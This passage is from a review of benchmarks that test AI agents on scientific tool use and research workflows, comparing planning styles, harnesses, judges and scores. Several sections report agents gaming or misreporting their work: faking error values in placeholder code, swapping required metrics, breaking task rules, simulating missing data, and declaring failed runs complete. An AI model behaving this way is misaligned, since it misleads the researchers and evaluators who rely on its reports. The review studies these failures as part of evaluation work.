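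This is the effect that the $\gamma$ term represents. GPT-4o would look far better than GPT-OSS-120B in a benchmark that used only ReAct, but worse in one that used only tool calling. The 1.5% figure doesn't show this because the statistical model appears to give each design a single effect for all three models, which dilutes a large effect on one of them.

The same problem could affect the comparison of planning horizons. Otani and colleagues had both agents write their calls as plain structured text, because the native tool-calling interface doesn't work for a whole plan. This gives both agents the same format, but step-by-step agents normally use the native interface, so some of Gemini-3-Flash's poor step-by-step results might come from the format.

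Seeing the result of every step helps an agent only if it also uses those results. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed a sample of ReAct runs and found that in 82% of those on workflow tasks, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained. In one simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file it needed. Errors followed, but the agent never went back to that mistake and later blamed the heating rate.

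### Does SciToolAgent win by planning or by knowing its tools?

One science agent that plans ahead did beat ReAct clearly. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SciToolAgent*, gave their agent more than 500 tools for biology, chemistry and materials science. They also built a graph by hand that records what each tool does, what formats it takes and returns, and which tools can follow one another. The agent uses the graph to plan:

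1. It finds the five tools whose descriptions best match the question.
2. For each of these, it looks up to three links away in the graph for five tools that would complement it.
3. It ranks the resulting candidates and keeps the best ten.
4. A language model arranges tools from this shortlist into a chain.

The ranking multiplies two similarities,

$$S(q, T_i) \times S(q, T_i \oplus T_j),$$

where $q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a tool from the first step, $T_j$ is a possible companion, and $\oplus$ joins their descriptions. A tool therefore ranks highly if it completes a pair that suits the question, even if its own description has little in common with it.

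One case study shows why this helps. The user wants a porous material that is stable above 400 °C, absorbs enough carbon dioxide and costs less than 100 yuan. The price tool accepts only CAS numbers, which identify chemicals in a registry, but the materials come as files of atomic structures. The agent has to convert each file to a text notation for molecules, and then convert that to a CAS number, before it can look up a price. The question doesn't mention these conversions, but the graph contains the formats, and SciToolAgent planned both steps, while ReAct ran into input errors.

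Ding and colleagues tested SciToolAgent on SciToolEval, their own set of 531 questions, of which 379 need more than one tool. Using GPT-4o, SciToolAgent answered 94% of all the questions correctly. On the questions that need several tools, it beat ReAct by about 20% and Reflexion by about 10%. They credit both the graph and planning the whole chain in advance. But ReAct had neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered. SciToolAgent can also retry a failed call and write a new chain if the first one doesn't solve the problem.

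ReAct's main difficulty in the test was probably finding the right few tools among hundreds. When Ding and colleagues built the benchmark, they produced the reference answers by running GPT-4o in a ReAct loop with only the tools relevant to each question. Three experts reviewed the results and may have corrected some, but ReAct must have worked reasonably well once someone had picked the tools.

A follow-up study, three of whose authors also worked on SciToolAgent, gives stronger evidence. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, left half of the tools out of the graph and tested the old agent again. They also tested a new agent that can look for tools outside the graph and add them to it. These are the shares of right answers on SciToolEval:

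| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SciToolAgent | 51.2% | 60.7% |
| ReAct | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| SciToolAgent-Evo | 82.8% | 78.0% |

SciToolAgent still planned the whole chain in advance, but it now did much worse than ReAct, so planning ahead alone can't have produced the original advantage. But the result doesn't show exactly what the agent was missing. It may have been unable to use the other half of the tools at all, which is a bigger handicap than not knowing how they fit together.

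An ablation of the new agent, SciToolAgent-Evo, separates the effects of knowledge and planning more cleanly. This agent also builds its tool chain before running it. When Tang and colleagues stopped it from adding newly discovered tools to its graph, its score on their own benchmark of 900 questions fell from 67.2% to 51.5%. Both versions planned equally far ahead, so the loss must come from what the agent knew about its tools.

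The graph also accounts for most of the saving in tokens. On the 900-question benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct used about 72,100 input tokens per task and SciToolAgent about 6,900. ReAct called the language model 8.2 times per task and SciToolAgent 4.7 times, so the total splits into two factors:

$$\underbrace{\frac{8.2}{4.7}}_{\text{more calls}} \times \underbrace{\frac{72{,}100/8.2}{6{,}900/4.7}}_{\text{longer input per call}} \approx 1.7 \times 6.0 \approx 10.$$

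Most of the difference in tokens comes from the length of each input, probably because ReAct's inputs describe far more tools. A ReAct agent given a shortlist of tools could save those tokens too.

### What matters more than the planning horizon

The ability to replan is one of the better explanations for the conflicting results. On databases and documents, upfront planners that could replan did about as well as step-by-step agents. In GeoAgentBench, upfront planners couldn't repair their plans and produced almost no usable maps. These tests used different tasks and models, and Otani and colleagues didn't run a version without replanning, so nobody has measured the effect of replanning directly.

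Knowledge of the field and its tools is the best-supported explanation. It explains why SciToolAgent's lead disappeared when its graph covered only half of the tools. Expert outlines probably helped CangLing-KnowFlow in a similar way, although its ablation couldn't isolate the effect of the outline library. Even in the experiment by Otani and colleagues, both agents' prompts contained the same ten worked examples, chosen because they resembled the question. The comparison is fair, but a planner with these examples hardly needs to invent a plan, and planning ahead might do worse without them.

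Ríos-García and colleagues tested a related question by placing the start of an earlier successful run in the agent's history. Workflow tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, follow a standard procedure, and one or two steps from the earlier run were enough to raise the success rate above the baseline. When the agent had to identify an unknown molecule or plan a chemical synthesis, it improved only if it received nearly the whole run.

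The stability of the environment probably matters too, but the evidence is weak. In one test, less forgiving tools hurt both styles about equally. But the data stayed the same throughout each run, and the change mainly produced more empty results, which prompted the upfront planner to replan.

Otani and colleagues tested agents on tasks outside laboratory science, each with a known answer and a known chain of calls that leads to it. They expect that deciding step by step may remain better for exploratory work. One example of such work is identifying the metal ions in an unknown solution, a task that Ríos-García and colleagues used. The agent has a limited sample, adds reagents, and watches for colours and solids. What it should add next depends on what it has just seen. If each of ten tests has two possible results, a plan that covers every case needs up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ endings, while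 a step-by-step agent makes only ten decisions.

Replanning after a failed call wouldn't solve this, because an unexpected colour is a valid observation, not a failure. The planner would need a different trigger, such as a result that contradicts the plan's assumptions. Ríos-García and colleagues didn't test agents that plan first and then execute. Corral's project page lists a planner among its agent designs, so researchers could compare planning ahead with deciding one step at a time on the same tasks.

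## What does real scientific work require that tool-use tests leave out?

In a tool-use test, someone has usually decided in advance which data to trust and what to measure, and nobody has to interpret the result. Research requires all three decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil an analysis even when every tool call is correct.

Suppose a scientist wants to know the average size of the nanoparticles in an electron-microscope image. Once every particle has an outline, the average takes a single tool call. The judgements around that call are harder:

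- Are the raw data reliable? Two touching particles can look like one large one, and part of the printed scale label can look like a particle.
- Which analysis fits? A method that separates touching particles may also cut long particles in two.
- What does the evidence support? One image may not be typical of the whole sample.
- Is it time to go back? If the outlines don't match the particles, the scientist has to redo them before reporting an average.

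A particle-sizing task like this is one of the 98 in *SciWorkBench*, which appeared in November 2026. Its designers, mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, divide experimental work into eight stages: hypothesis, raw data, data cleaning, preliminary analysis, in-depth analysis, modelling, conclusion and revision. Experts proposed 647 tasks based on published papers or their own research. Only 15.1% remained after automated checks, review by independent experts and trial runs with agents.

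The prompt describes the scientific problem but not how to solve it, so agents have no reference trajectory to follow. They write and run their own code without internet access. Many tasks cover only one or a few of the eight stages, so a good score on a data-cleaning task doesn't show that the agent could take a project from hypothesis to conclusion.

### One task from start to finish

The one task that the *SciWorkBench* team has published in detail is about ruthenium oxide, a catalyst that helps to produce oxygen from water in acid. Some forms of it last far longer than others. The agent has to choose the explanation that best fits the data:

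- M0: ruthenium dissolves
- M1: the oxidation state of the ruthenium atoms changes
- M2: water and protons inside the bulk of the catalyst play the main role
- M3: the stability of the interface where the reaction takes place plays the main role
- M4: the bulk and the interface act together

The work has four main steps.

1. **Check the data.** The agent receives 118 files from a published article, including 72 curves and almost half a million numerical values. It has to verify that the files are intact and assess the relevance of each one. Some figures come without their underlying numbers, and the agent must not invent precision by reading points off the picture. If the data are too damaged for a fair comparison, it may decline to choose, as long as it identifies the fault.

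2. **Decide what to calculate.** The instructions don't list the quantities. One of those in the reference solution is the ratio between the lifetimes of two forms of the catalyst, 549 hours and 64.1 seconds:

$$\frac{549 \times 3600}{64.1} \approx 30{,}833.$$

An agent that overlooked the units would get 8.6, and the division would run without an error.

3. **Compare the explanations.** Only about 0.05% of the ruthenium dissolved, which counts against M0. The energy at which ruthenium absorbs X-rays depends on its oxidation state, and it shifted by just 0.068 electronvolts over the catalyst's life, which counts against M1. Other measurements differ greatly between samples. One sample released 64 times as much water as another when heated, and capacitance per unit of area, a surface property, differed by a factor of eight. The reference answer is M4.

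4. **State the conclusion and its limits.** The agent has to trace its conclusion back to the data through at least 12 linked pieces of reasoning. It should present M4 as the best of the five candidates, not as proof that no other mechanism is possible.

The rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, divides 100 points like this:

| Part of the work | Points |
|---|---|
| Checking the data | 20 |
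| Calculated values | 30 |
| Comparing the five explanations | 25 |
| Report and chain of evidence | 20 |
| File inventory, formats and figure | 5 |

Choosing M4 is worth only 5 of the 25 points for the comparison. An agent that argued carefully for a different explanation would also lose 2 points for its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but it could in principle still score 93. A mean score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that an agent reached the right conclusion 57% of the time. The instructions identify the source article, so a model might remember its conclusion from training, but it would gain little by repeating it because the choice carries so few points.

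Even this task leaves out some of a scientist's work. The agent doesn't have to come up with the five explanations or organize the measurements, which are already in tidy tables.

### Scores and typical failures

The *SciWorkBench* team tested 13 pairs of a model and a harness, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. These three had the highest mean scores:

| Pair | All tasks | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
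|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 57.38 | 54.46 | 61.18 | 56.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 57.31 | 51.52 | 67.59 | 51.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code | 49.43 | 44.38 | 51.99 | 57.23 |

The lowest score was 22.12. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer.

Average scores that include partial credit can make agents look closer to finishing the work than they are. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 scientific workflows. Its designers have released 97 of them and tested agents on those. The agents' average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but the agents fully completed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the workflows.

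The *SciWorkBench* team found three recurring kinds of failure. They illustrate these with selected cases, which don't show how common each kind is.

Agents often know the relevant science but don't turn it into the right procedure. When a magnetic material shows hysteresis, its response depends on whether the applied field is rising or falling, so the measurements form a loop with two branches. Some agents recognised the hysteresis but failed to separate the branches by the order in which the instrument recorded the data. In a more serious case, an agent had to measure proteins from mass-spectrometry data, but the raw files were missing. It built a simulated analysis from protein sequences and annotations instead of concluding that the measurement was impossible.

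Agents also have trouble combining different kinds of evidence. To measure nanoparticles, an agent has to recognise them by sight, outline them in pixels and convert the pixels to real lengths. Some agents just estimated the sizes by eye. Others relied only on brightness and counted parts of the background as particles.

The remaining weakness is self-correction. One agent simulated a chemical reaction and then varied the settings that control the simulation's accuracy. The results were nearly identical each time, which normally means the settings are precise enough. But the results would also be identical if the settings had no effect, for instance because the code ignored them. The agent confirmed that the runs finished but did not confirm that the settings had any effect. It could have tried a deliberately crude setting to see whether the results got worse.

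Agents that don't check their work in this way may also treat it as finished. In *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of unsuccessful runs in Claude Code ended with the agent declaring the work complete.

### The same model in two harnesses

Four models took all the *SciWorkBench* tasks in both harnesses:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.85 | 46.97 | +14.12 |
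| Kimi K3 | 40.82 | 47.42 | +6.60 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.63 | 32.04 | −5.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.59 | 22.12 | −15.47 |

The choice of harness affects each model differently, although the average change between Codex and Claude Code is only −0.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, is last of the four models in Codex and a close second in Claude Code. In the formula $S_{m,d} = \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{m,d}$, the general effect of the harness, $\beta_d$, is almost the same for both harnesses, but its fit with each model, $\gamma_{m,d}$, varies greatly.

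The agents made few attempts at each task, so chance explains some of the variation, but it probably doesn't explain the largest effects. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 9 to 20 points higher in Claude Code in all three subject groups, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 to 18 points lower in all three. Seed2.1 Pro's smaller change is less certain, because its score fell in two groups and rose in the third. *SciWorkBench* doesn't explain what in the harnesses causes these differences.

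Each of the two leading models ran only in its own developer's harness. They also used different settings for how long to reason, with GPT-5.6 Sol on "max" and Opus 5 on "high". Their nearly equal scores therefore reflect the combination of model, harness and reasoning setting, and either model might do better or worse in another set-up.

### When a contestant is also the judge

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex graded all the answers in *SciWorkBench*, including its own, and came first by an average of 0.07 points per task. Over 98 tasks, that is about seven rubric points, fewer than a complete table comparing the five explanations earns in the ruthenium task alone.

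The judge wasn't told which model had produced the work, and it graded in a separate environment. This removes any bias that a model's name could cause, but the judge could still prefer code or writing that resembles its own. Blinding also can't prevent shared mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol gets a method wrong when solving a task, it may accept the same error when grading. A rubric written by experts helps most when it specifies the answer, such as a ratio of 30,833, and less when the judge has to decide whether a reason is "data-driven".

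*SciWorkBench* reports no comparison between the judge's scores and those of human experts, and leaves further validation of the judge to future work. Without that comparison, the top two pairs are best treated as tied.

You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, used the same judge but tested it. Their benchmark has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. The agent receives a brief like the one a group leader might give at the start of a project, and has to deliver numerical results and a scientific paper. A program checks the numbers, and the judge grades the rest, using the files and the record of the run as well as the paper. Some criteria are "blockers", which are essential to the scientific validity of the work. The others measure quality. The score is

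$$S = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \dfrac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the numbers and all blockers pass,} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is 0, 1 or 2 for each quality criterion and $w_i$ is its weight. Unlike in the ruthenium task, good marks elsewhere can't make up for a wrong result.

Experts then reviewed all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at one of its reasoning settings and found nine unfair failures. Only one was the judge's fault. The other eight came from flaws in the tasks, such as unclear instructions or overly strict numerical limits. Correcting all nine raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The judge also graded the physicists' own papers or manuscripts for 33 of the tasks and gave them an average of 96.2%, although the material for three tasks failed a blocker.

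You and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same runs, which gives some idea of how much the choice of judge matters:

| Runs by | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (168 runs) | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (166 runs) | 37 | 44 |

The two judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, passed almost the same number of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but Opus 5.5 passed seven more of Opus 5.5's runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Either Opus 5.5 is too lenient with itself or GPT-5.6 Sol is too strict with Claude models, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. The effect is about four percentage points either way, and a much smaller bias would be enough to change which pair came first in *SciWorkBench*.

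### What other science benchmarks score

ScienceAgentBench has 102 separate data-analysis tasks from four disciplines, so an agent doesn't have to carry its findings from one analysis into the next. (SciAgentBench, on which longer workflows had lower success rates, is a different benchmark.) *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 43.1% success rate on ScienceAgentBench with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Its system designs a team of agents for each task and revises the team after feedback from a model judge. The system beat both a single agent and a fixed team, but other models didn't all benefit in the same way.

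In gravitational-wave astronomy, evaluators can often replace a judge with an exact measurement. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) presents eight tasks about the ripples in space-time that merging black holes produce. In one, the agent must build a fast approximation of waveforms that normally require simulations that need a lot of computing power. Agents test their own models as they work, but a fixed program calculates the final score on the full set of test data.

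The separate program is necessary because some agents tested themselves badly:

- Claude Opus 4.7 evaluated its waveform model on only 20 of the test samples.
- GPT-5.5 and two other models replaced the required error measure with a different one.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models on four tasks, with made-up error values written into the code.
- Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest error on a task that required an explicit formula, but it used a learned representation that the rules prohibited.

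A step-level score could miss all four problems, because the code can run without an error in each case.

The results also varied widely between tasks. Several agents predicted the frequencies at which a merged black hole "rings" with a typical error of about $10^{-12}$, when $10^{-6}$ would have been enough, but the best waveform model had an error about 30 times the target. Islam and colleagues required agents to try at least 20 approaches to each task, and later attempts were typically no better than earlier ones (the median correlation between an attempt's position and its error was 0.00). This suggests the agents were often working through a list instead of learning from their results, although the rules encouraged this by requiring so many approaches. The newest Claude model with scores is Opus 4.8, so these results may not apply to current agents.

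*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tasks automatically and makes them harder if agents can solve them with a shortcut. In one biology task, the agent has to count the original molecules in a sample. Each molecule carries a short DNA tag that is copied with it in the laboratory, so the number of different tags gives the answer. The revised version includes realistic reading errors. If the sequencing machine misreads one letter of a tag, a simple count treats the misread tag as a new molecule. The agent has to notice that some tags are almost identical and that the faulty ones appear in few reads. In all three attempts, the agents counted every different tag and got the wrong answer.

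Kim and colleagues also compared their materials-science tasks with MatTools, an existing benchmark on the use of materials-science software. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | MatTools | Tasks generated by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks generated by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.7% | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
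| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 21.3% | 29.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is only four points behind Opus 5 on MatTools but more than 60 points behind on the generated tasks. A tool-use test on which every model scores over 90% can therefore hide large differences in how well they analyse data. The strongest models score almost as well on the generated tasks as on MatTools, so the new tasks may not stay difficult for long.

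Some of the lower scores may come from the tasks themselves. The system was designed to keep the harder versions, and models wrote the reference answers, so a good analysis can count as a failure if the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous. When two models rated how clearly each question led to a checkable answer, MatTools averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 3.49 and 3.93 for the two generated sets.

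*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also tests how well agents judge what the evidence supports. Agents have to reach the conclusions of systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. On 185 recent reviews, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an F1 score of only 0.411 for the facts in its conclusions.

### Near-perfect calculations, unfinished research

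Agents do far better when someone has already reduced the scientific problem to a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra in Codex got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code got 46.

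The problems are real research calculations, and the agents had to find the method themselves. In one, they had to calculate a quantity called the Page time for a particular black hole in four-dimensional space-time. The expected solution is to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

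Several other answers from GPT-6 Astra that at first seemed wrong were correct. When the experts checked, they found the errors in their own solutions. The scores come from one run per problem, so a gap of three problems between the two leading models could be partly chance.

It is tempting to compare the 98% with the best score of 57.38 in *SciWorkBench*, but the models and tasks are different, and one number is a share of correct answers while the other is an average of rubric points. *FrontierPhysics* offers a closer comparison because it used the same two models in the same harnesses, at the same maximum reasoning setting:

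| | Correct calculations, *TheoPhysEval* | Successful projects, *FrontierPhysics* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 98% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 92% | 27.4% |

The tasks still differ in several ways. The *FrontierPhysics* projects are based on work that took people at least two weeks, include computational and experimental physics, and have many more requirements that an agent can miss. Their greater length alone would lower the success rate.

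But length and calculation errors don't explain all the failures. You et al. report that Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs but passed in 27.4% once the judge applied the blockers. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 39.3% and 23.2%. About 40% of each model's runs with correct numbers therefore failed on a requirement such as justifying the method, considering an important source of error or drawing a sound conclusion.

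The experts who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's runs also found a lack of rigorous thinking in 48% of the 143 failed runs, a lack of expert intuition in 34% and poor use of the literature in 27%, and a run could have several of these problems. Mistakes in physics were not the main problem. A typical lapse in rigour was to test a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result itself.

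In one task, agents had to find a characteristic distance in the distribution of galaxies, but their program always returned a precise value, even for data that contained no such pattern. In another, they had to study a quantum system by measuring a simulated device, but they skipped the calibration and took more measurements than a real experiment would allow. A test that checks only whether the agent made valid tool calls would not detect either problem.

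Chandra and colleagues explain that success at calculations doesn't carry over directly to research because a physicist first has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this and tend to propose questions about uninteresting details. They say they haven't measured either weakness.

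Current agents can succeed at some open-ended work. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) has six discovery campaigns, including ones on DNA-cutting enzymes, biosensors and catalysts. To succeed, an agent must pass both a discovery test and a learning test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of 18 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12. Both succeeded in all three enzyme trials, but on the biosensors GPT-6 Astra succeeded twice and Opus 5.5 never did.
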